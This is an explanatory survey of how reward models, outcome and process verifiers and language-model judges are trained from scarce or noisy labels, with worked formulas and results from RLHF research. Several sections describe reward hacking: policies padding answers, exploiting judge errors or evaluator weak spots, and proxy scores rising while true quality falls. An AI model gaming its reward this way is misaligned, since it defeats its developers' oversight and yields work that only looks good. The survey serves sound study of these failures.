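# Learning reward and evaluator models from few or no ground-truth labels

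## What reward and evaluator models are, and what labels tell them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's behaviour so that the scores can be used to train the system. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the system makes an attempt, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward behaviour more likely. In chess, the reward can simply be whether the program wins. But nobody has a formula for how clear an explanation is or how tactful a piece of advice is, so developers fit a model to examples of human judgment and use its output as the reward.

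The policy is the system being trained. An evaluator is any learned model that scores or compares a policy's behaviour, and a reward model is an evaluator whose score serves as the reward during training. Developers also use evaluators to pick the best of many candidate answers without training the policy further. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that in both uses the result is only as reliable as the evaluator.

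Evaluators usually learn from labels. A ground-truth label is a verdict that people accept as correct independently of the evaluator being trained. These labels are expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply them, so many researchers try to build evaluators with few or no labels. Related methods generate many candidate reward functions and keep those that do best on a chosen measure, called the fitness function.

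### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks an assistant why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A gives the right cause (starch recrystallises quickly at temperatures just above freezing) and recommends the freezer. Answer B is longer and more polished but wrongly gives dry air as the cause. A developer shows both answers to a person, who picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Say 100 people compare the two answers and 75 pick A.

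A pairwise reward model turns such choices into scores. It is typically a language model whose last layer, the one that predicts words, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number. It reads the question with one answer and outputs a score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*:

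P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Inverting the formula gives the score gap as the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% preference (odds of 3 to 1) therefore means a gap of ln 3, about 1.10, and a 90% preference (odds of 9 to 1) means a gap of about 2.20.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises the log-likelihood loss, which for one comparison is

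loss = −ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. For the bread pair, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69 over the 100 people. A gap of 1.10 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.56. A gap of 3, equivalent to predicting that 95% of people prefer A, gives 0.80, so the overconfident prediction has a higher loss here than no preference either way. Each vote for A pushes the gap up with a force equal to the predicted chance of B winning, and each vote for B pushes it down with a force equal to the predicted chance of A winning. The loss is lowest at 1.10 because these forces balance there (75 × 0.25 = 25 × 0.75).

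In practice, developers usually collect a few votes on each of thousands of pairs, rather than 100 votes on one pair, and rely on the network to generalize to answers that nobody has compared. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank sets of four to nine answers, on a dataset with 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but these aren't 36 independent labels. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

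Now add 5 to every score. A goes from 1.10 to 6.10, B goes from 0 to 5, and every predicted comparison stays exactly as it was. A score of 6.10 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, since both answers could be terrible. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy for this reason, as opposed to an absolute measuring device. (Scores are also meaningful only between items that similar comparisons connect, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes.)

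To give the scores a fixed meaning, a developer needs an anchor, which is a ground-truth label that settles their direction, zero point or scale. If a food chemist confirms that A is right and B is wrong, the developer can set zero between their scores, so that a positive score suggests a right answer, at least for similar examples. Ouyang and colleagues used their labellers' own written answers as the anchor, shifting all scores so that those answers averaged zero. Centring the scores on zero without an anchor makes them convenient for training but adds no knowledge of which answers are acceptable. Plentiful preference labels usually settle the direction, but an evaluator built without labels may sort answers into two groups without showing which group is good.

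### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the fitted scores to work. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Ouyang and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-3, a language model. The policy writes an answer to the bread question, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes well-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with a strength β, holds the policy near its starting point. What the algorithm maximises, on average over the policy's answers y to questions x, is

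r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy's probability of giving the answer and π₀ is the starting policy's. If the starting policy gave A and B equally often and nothing else, the optimum at β = 1 would be to give A 75% of the time. At β = 0.5 it would be 90%. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither figure, so RLHF can do without a true zero point. The human labels here are the comparisons, plus the written demonstrations that Ouyang and colleagues used to prepare the starting policy.

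Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the learned score with a check of the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. The check may compare strings, test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent or run a program against test cases. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses all of these, along with a language model that compares the answer with the known one. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on answer checks and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, and the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. No human compared answers or graded reasoning during that training, but somebody had to supply a correct answer or a set of test cases for each problem, so the method moves the labelling work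 to writing the problems.

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a policy may pad its answers because the labellers tended to pick longer ones. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. For general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

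### Labels for outcomes, steps and verdicts

When a question has a right answer, developers can label each response correct or incorrect instead of collecting preferences. In one problem from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Each person gets 96 / 16 = 6 cookies, so an outcome label records whether a solution ended in 6. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them all automatically, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. They called this model a verifier, but other authors use that word for the checking program itself, so "outcome reward model" is more specific. Because its scores are probabilities of being correct, they have a fixed zero point, which a pairwise model's scores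 lack.

An outcome label depends only on the final answer, not on how the solution reached it. A solver who adds the four batches to the two dozen also gets 6, so that solution is labeled correct. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that such false positives occur in their data.

A step label records whether one step in a chain of reasoning is correct, and would mark "4 + 2" as the mistake. Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a process reward model to predict the label of each step. Their score for a whole solution is the product of the steps' probabilities of being correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and one step at 0.2 among nine at 0.98 lowers the score to 0.17. On a set of recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 sampled solutions per question to choose from, the process model's top pick was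 right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. The two models had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to step labels alone. The process model also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds trained on identical solutions, but the step labels in that experiment came from a large process reward model instead of people.

Developers can also label steps without human annotators. One method estimates a step's quality by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of these models beyond mathematics, in code, robotics and agents.

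The remaining kind of evaluator is the judge, a language model that reads outputs and gives a verdict in words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats: picking the better of two answers, grading one answer alone, and grading with a reference answer. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the paper, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when it compared two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict after their order was swapped only 65% of the time. In 20 tests on mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, which fell to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. The reference answer is a ground-truth label, even though the judge wasn't trained on it.

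Developers can also train a judge on preference labels. The usual method, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, gives the judge a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared the options using one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When it was only prompted to reason before its verdict, the model matched 67.75% of the held-out labels in UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons on general instructions. Pairwise reward models and the better of the trained judges reached 73–74%, so training on labels added about six points on data like the training data. Even a prompted judge usually depends on preference labels, because most of the language models that serve as judges have already been through RLHF. Papers such as *Making Evaluation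 Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) use "generative reward model" for an evaluator that writes out its judgment before settling on a preference.

### Why labels run short

The obvious reason to use few labels is cost. Christiano and colleagues' contractors made about the cheapest kind of human judgment, comparing two clips in three to five seconds. The researchers still considered it prohibitively expensive to have people supply the reward directly for the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that training takes. Checking a line of a proof costs more, because it needs someone who can follow the proof. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat their human labelling under different conditions, so they used a model's labels in their matched experiment.

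People also disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, which supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%. More labels of this kind give a better estimate of what the average labeller prefers, but they can't establish which response is better when opinion is split. The choice of labellers also matters. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time.

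Random samples also contain few examples of rare failures, which may be the ones that matter most. The same researchers asked labellers to flag about a dozen properties of each output, including violent content and harmful advice, and most flags were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between models. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers will appear about three times in 30,000 random ones, which leaves very few examples for fitting or testing an evaluator.

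For some tasks, more money would not buy the labels, because people cannot judge the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues at first had labellers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, observe that there is often no reference answer outside mathematics, code and similar domains. Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to disappear as domains became more complex. The hardest case is work beyond the ability of any available expert, where a human label would record only whether the output looked convincing.

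### Training, choosing settings and testing

Developers use labels for more than training. Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of their comparisons from each reward model they fitted, and used them to adjust the regularisation, a setting that limits how closely the model fits its training data. The held-back comparisons therefore affected the fitted model even though it was not trained on them. Similarly, a method that trains on no labels still depends on them if its developer uses accuracy on known answers to choose when to stop training, which prompt to give a judge, or which layer of a network to read a signal from.

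Testing needs labels that were not used for either of the other two jobs. If 20 settings each guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no cases, each will average 50%, but the best of the 20 will typically score around 59%. A developer who chose that setting and reported its score on the same cases would overstate its accuracy by about nine points. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against a related leak by splitting their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

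The test labels also have to match the task the model is meant to do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that identifying correct final answers and finding the faulty step are different abilities, so a process reward model needs a test with step labels. It also warns against grading a policy with the same family of judge that supplied its training reward. Such a test is circular because any judge error the policy has learned to exploit is likely to raise its test score too.

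## How an evaluator's quality depends on its labels

Labels make an evaluator accurate mainly on the kinds of answers that people labelled. During training, a policy moves towards the answers the evaluator scores highest, which may be a kind with few labels. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to an evaluator's quality unless we also know which answers the labels cover, how many labels are wrong, and what the labellers were judging.

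### Number and coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast a Bradley–Terry reward model improves with more comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, so that training only has to find the weights. This is like fitting just the last layer of a language model. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

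error ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, and a model with more features needs more of them.

The error is the root-mean-square mistake in the fitted score gaps, measured only over the pairs in the dataset. If the two answers in every pair are equally long, the model can put any weight on length without adding to this error. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers, and the developer would have seen no sign of this problem in the data.

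Rare comparisons cause similar trouble. Suppose people compare answers A and B 1,000 times, but A and C only once. A is the best of the three, and 75% of people would prefer it to C. There is a 25% chance that the single voter picks C, in which case the best fit puts C as far above A as the model allows. If the model caps gaps at 4 points, C scores 4 points above A when it should score 1.1 points below. This error of 5.1 points, spread over 1,001 comparisons, adds only about 0.16 to the root-mean-square error. But a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer would then always give C, losing 1.1 points each time. Since there is a 25% chance of this happening, the policy's expected loss is about 0.27 points, and more comparisons between A and B won't reduce it.

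Zhu and colleagues prove that for every dataset size n above 1, there are cases like this in which the score-maximising policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1. They also prove that a pessimistic method, which lowers the scores of answers that the data represents poorly, fixes the problem. C would take a large deduction, and the policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee requires the data to cover good answers, since a pessimistic method can't find an excellent answer that nobody compared. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting policy is one way to be pessimistic.

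Their analysis also shows that treating each ranking as a single observation makes better use of the same labels than splitting it into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues do. Both methods converge on the right weights, but estimates from whole rankings vary less in large samples.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of what happens when a policy is strongly optimized against an imperfect reward model. The specific numbers are dated because they come from GPT-3-era models, but researchers still use the paper's formulas.

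"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. The gold model, taken from Ouyang and colleagues, had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With more optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

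To describe the curves, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average of ln(π/π₀), the same quantity that the RLHF penalty charges for. With d = √KL, the gold scores R followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d),

where a governs the early gains and b governs how quickly they erode. Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop: d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n has a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

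More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same data four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, while four times as much data improved it substantially. Larger reward models gained faster from extra data, though they didn't get past the 2,000-comparison threshold much sooner. (The researchers noted that this last finding contradicted some of their other internal results.)

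Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected share of any high score that reflects true quality is Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(noise)). When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, the true reward would never fall as the proxy rose, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so selection on noise can't be the whole explanation. Something else must go wrong at high scores, and poor coverage is a plausible cause.

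In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and had the same effect as stopping early. This is some evidence against the suggestion that the penalty supplies useful pessimism, though they warned that the result could depend on their training settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference labels without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. With GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit in KL. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

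### What larger datasets show

Gao and colleagues' labels agreed with their gold standard by construction, but large collections of public preference data have no such guarantee. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after curation. They used these to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

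In experiments on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, training on 12 million more uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas curated pairs kept improving the results. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The comparison used the average score on six benchmarks, most of which measure how often a reward model scores the better answer above the worse one.

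This curation relied heavily on human labels. Annotators verified a "gold" set of pairs, and language models labelled many more, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The researchers also used the gold set to choose which version of the reward model to keep, to find its weak spots, and to train a second reward model that filtered the remaining millions of pairs. In an experiment on one round of the process, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from language models alone.

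The gain from labels also depended on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good answer to that request should contain, and to 3.2 when they also followed a checking protocol using search engines and AI assistants. In this setting, a carefully checked label was therefore worth several quick ones, although the experiments covered only one round and the benchmark averages can hide differences between tasks.

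Liu and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that the curation had discarded. Adding these pairs back raised the best model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The discarded labels were probably wrong more often than right, because random labels would not have helped, swapped or not.

### Wrong labels

Return to a pair where 90% of people prefer answer A, and suppose that 25% of the labels get flipped at random. A now wins with probability

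0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

The fitted gap is the log of the odds, so it falls from ln 9 = 2.20 at 90% to ln(7/3) = 0.85 at 70%. More labels won't restore it, because the proportion in the labels converges to 70%.

When 25% of labels are flipped at random, a true preference p becomes 0.25 + 0.5p. This preserves the order of the answers but shrinks the gaps between their scores, measured in log-odds. A 60% preference looks like 55%, which halves its gap, while a 99% preference looks like 74.5%, and its gap drops from 4.60 to 1.07. No gap can exceed ln 3, about 1.10. A developer can't undo this by multiplying all the scores by a constant, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. Close preferences also take more votes to detect, since telling 55% from an even split takes about four times as many votes as telling 60% from one.

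A developer who knows the flip rate can easily correct the 70% vote to (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.90. But the votes alone don't reveal the flip rate. A 70% vote could come from a 90% preference with careless labellers or from careful labellers who split 70 to 30. To tell these apart, the developer needs some pairs with known answers or other evidence of the labellers' reliability.

Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Suppose labellers reverse the true preference 60% of the time when the worse answer is more polished. A true 90% preference for the better answer then appears in the labels as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%. The model learns to prefer the worse answer in these cases, and collecting more of the same labels makes it more confident in that preference.

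Real datasets differ enough in label quality to greatly affect the evaluators trained on them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier results on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored below 55%, close to guessing, when trained on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two popular preference datasets. The researchers who ran that test blamed noisy labels. Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters did not pass 60% when trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the original HelpSteer, but exceeded 80% with HelpSteer2. These datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of noise.

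For their own data, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. Raw agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's κ (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.489. They then kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs where those votes still disagreed widely or averaged near zero, which raised agreement to 0.878. Some of that increase comes automatically from removing the votes that disagreed. The filter also removes contested cases, so a reward model trained on the remaining 7,118 pairs gets few examples of what people disagree about.

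Using labels that record how strongly people preferred an answer improved a reward model. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on which answer people preferred scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and weighting each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised the score to 92.7. A model trained to predict ratings of individual answers scored 93.0. Training the rating model further on the weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7, so ratings and comparisons may complement each other somewhat.

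### What the labeller was comparing

An accurate label can still mislead if the developer misinterprets it. Developers usually assume that people comparing clips of behaviour favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people respond more to regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions.

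Consider a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In one, the robot walks towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the other, it walks in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away. The summed reward is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts an even split. When the outcome of each action is certain, regret is

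V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the best total reward still available from a position. The good clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the bad one has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Passing the difference through the sigmoid predicts that 98% of people prefer the good clip, which seems much closer to what people would do.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on human preferences in a grid-world game. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and reward functions learned with it led to policies that matched human interests better. The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where the person has little expertise, which is also where labels are hardest to get.

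If people compare regret but the developer fits summed reward, the result approximates the optimal advantage rather than a reward function, as the follow-up paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows. The optimal advantage is how much an action changes the expected total reward compared with acting optimally. In the robot example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

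The exact advantage still leads to the right behaviour when it is used as a reward. It also makes learning easier, because each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences, and this may be why the usual assumption works so well in practice. The best action in every position should score exactly 0, but if estimation errors push some scores above 0, the steps around a loop may add up to a positive total, and the policy can get more reward by circling than by reaching the goal. An advantage function also depends on the layout of the task. If someone builds a wall across the robot's route, a reward of −1 per step will still favour the shortest way round, but the old advantages will favour steps toward the wall.

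The choice between the regret model and the summed-reward model makes no difference when people compare complete answers to a single question, because the regret model reduces to the summed-reward model when both clips start in the same place, finish the task and involve no randomness. The choice matters more when people compare fragments of a longer task or single turns in a conversation.

### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

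The problems so far involve too few labels, bad labels or misread ones, but some ambiguity about the reward function would remain even with infinitely many perfect labels. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons of behaviour. They call a reward function partially identifiable when the data narrows it down only to a set of functions that fit equally well.

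Some changes to a reward can't be detected by comparisons. The simplest is adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score. Another is possible in tasks with many steps. If we assign any number φ to each position and add φ(next position) − φ(current position) to the reward for each step, the additions over a whole clip sum to φ(end) − φ(start). Two clips with the same start and end therefore gain the same amount, so comparing them can't detect the change. Using V as φ turns the robot's reward of −1 per step into the advantage function's values of 0 and −2.

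Demonstrations leave even more open. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything an expert does.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare data sources and uses by which changes to the reward leave each one unaffected. For example, RLHF works just as well without a fixed zero point, but a developer who wants to withhold every answer that scores below zero needs one.

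Labels can also be too consistent. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons of summed reward may fail to identify a suitable reward function when people always choose the better clip. Consistent choices show that A beats B and B beats C, but not whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. That difference matters when a policy must choose between a certain B and a gamble on A or C. If people's choices vary somewhat, a 95% vote indicates a larger gap in quality than a 55% vote. In their analysis, regret-based comparisons don't have this weakness.

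Someone's choices depend on both what they want and how well they pursue it. A person who picks A may want A and choose well, or want B and choose as badly as possible. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. An evaluator therefore needs some assumption about how people make mistakes, which a developer can't get from the choices alone.

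### How two thresholds fix the scale

Sometimes a small amount of a different kind of label removes the ambiguity. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study this for reward models that try to represent disagreement. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express a split vote only by moving two scores closer together. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s, so that it can distinguish a mediocre answer from one that divides people. The probability that A beats B is

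Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with Bradley–Terry scores, votes leave the zero point open. Here they leave the scale open too: means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same votes as means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

Their solution is to ask about answers one at a time. Fix two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, for example "acceptable" and "good", and find the probability that an answer clears each. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals those probabilities. Then

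s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of people find answer A acceptable and 31% find it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, so the average r and the spread s are both 0.67. If 69% find answer B acceptable and 50% find it good, then r = 1 and s = 2. B has the higher average and far more disagreement, but a direct comparison would show only that B wins 56% of the time.

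The two anchors that Fang and colleagues say are enough are thresholds, not labels. Their proof assumes we know the exact probability that each answer clears each threshold, and estimating these probabilities requires threshold labels on many answers. Their error bound shrinks only as the numbers of comparisons and threshold labels both grow. The formulas above fix the scale without using the comparisons, though the comparisons do help with accuracy. How few threshold labels could work depends on how well the network generalizes. Comparisons usually connect only answers to the same question, so anchoring one question helps with another only if the network has learned to score both on a common scale.

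The threshold labels in their experiments came from models rather than people. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored the answers, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. These labels set a scale, but they don't establish that an answer above the upper threshold is good, and they carry over any errors the scoring model makes.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, the Gaussian model scored 73.2% on RewardBench without thresholds and 78.4% to 82.1% with them. In reinforcement learning, the versions with thresholds stayed stable while the plain Gaussian model's results deteriorated through reward hacking, as measured by another reward model. The method still worked well with half of the threshold labels. However, these extra labels came from stronger models and the baselines never received them, so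 some of the improvement may come from the stronger models' knowledge. On a separate test of human votes, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3%, while one version with thresholds scored 58.2%.

### Benchmark accuracy and training value

Most of the comparisons above rely on benchmark accuracy, but developers want a reward model that trains a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the connection between the two. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, all written by the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs and trained a separate copy of the Llama model on them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

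Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of how well the trained policies performed, and the benchmark's overall score had a correlation of 0.77 with their performance. That correlation is useful but imprecise, because with nine models a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also examined many measures before finding the best predictor. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies.

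A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the result of training better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, which fits the coverage problem Zhu and colleagues analysed.

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this happens when the reward varies little across the policy's current answers. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores nearly all of those answers within 0.01 points of each other, the policy gets almost no signal about how to improve. A reward model that makes some mistakes but separates the answers clearly can improve the policy faster. A benchmark that measures accuracy can't detect this difference, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The best reward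 model also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give another policy's answers more widely spread scores.

Newer benchmarks have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, on prompts that are largely new. The paper reports that scores closely track best-of-n results, but claims only that the benchmark provides a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning results could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A developer who switches to a new policy may therefore need a new reward model as well, even if the old one still tops the benchmark.

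## Making a small set of labels go further

Developers who can collect only a few labels have four main ways to get more from them. They can choose carefully which pairs people label, have a reward model label more data, turn labels on final answers into labels on steps, or train the evaluator on tasks where good labels are easy to get. All four still depend on ground-truth or preference labels, and the headline figure often understates how many.

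### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning uses the model's current uncertainty to choose what people label next. The developer has people label a small random batch of pairs, fits a reward model, ranks the unlabelled pairs by how informative their labels would be, and sends the top ones to the labellers. The developer repeats the fitting, ranking and labelling until the budget runs out.

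To measure how informative a label would be, the developer can fit several reward models to the same labels from different random starting points. If p is one model's predicted probability that A beats B, the expected information gain is

gain = H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. Suppose two of four models give A a 90% chance and the other two give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The label would therefore give about 0.53 bits of information about which models are right. If all four models predict 50%, the gain is zero, because both results are equally likely under every model and neither would help tell which models are right.

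*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, also describes rules based on Fisher information, which measures how much information a label gives about a model's parameters. Some of these rules choose the labeller as well as the pair, so a question about drug doses could go to a pharmacist. For a Bradley–Terry comparison, Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option is preferred. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so a label on the evenly matched pair gives about five times as much information, other things being equal. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) similarly presents a method that queries pairs with small differences in reward, and proves a bound on how many labels the method needs.

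In practice, it has been hard to save money by choosing what to label, despite the fivefold difference in value per label. Christiano and colleagues chose clips by how much their reward models disagreed, and reported that this made results worse on some tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a disagreement rule on 12 control tasks with artificial labels that always favoured the clip with the higher total reward. With this rule, one method, PreferenceEKF, matched or beat the other methods on most tasks, but it did so badly on two tasks that its average compared poorly with random selection. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better using the disagreement rule than using random selection. The researchers suspect that the crowd's labels mixed several preferences, which their models could not represent.

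*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection on language models and found that random selection was hard to beat with the same labelling budget. It used an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment method that skips the reward model. The active method selected cases where the policy was uncertain, then filtered the pairs by the gap between their rewards.

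Pairs of answers that a model scores about equally are often pairs that people disagree about, so their labels are noisy. Models fitted to the same few labels can also share a mistake. If they have all learned that longer answers are better, they will all confidently prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one, and a rule that picks pairs by model disagreement will never select that pair for labelling. A random sample will eventually include such a pair.

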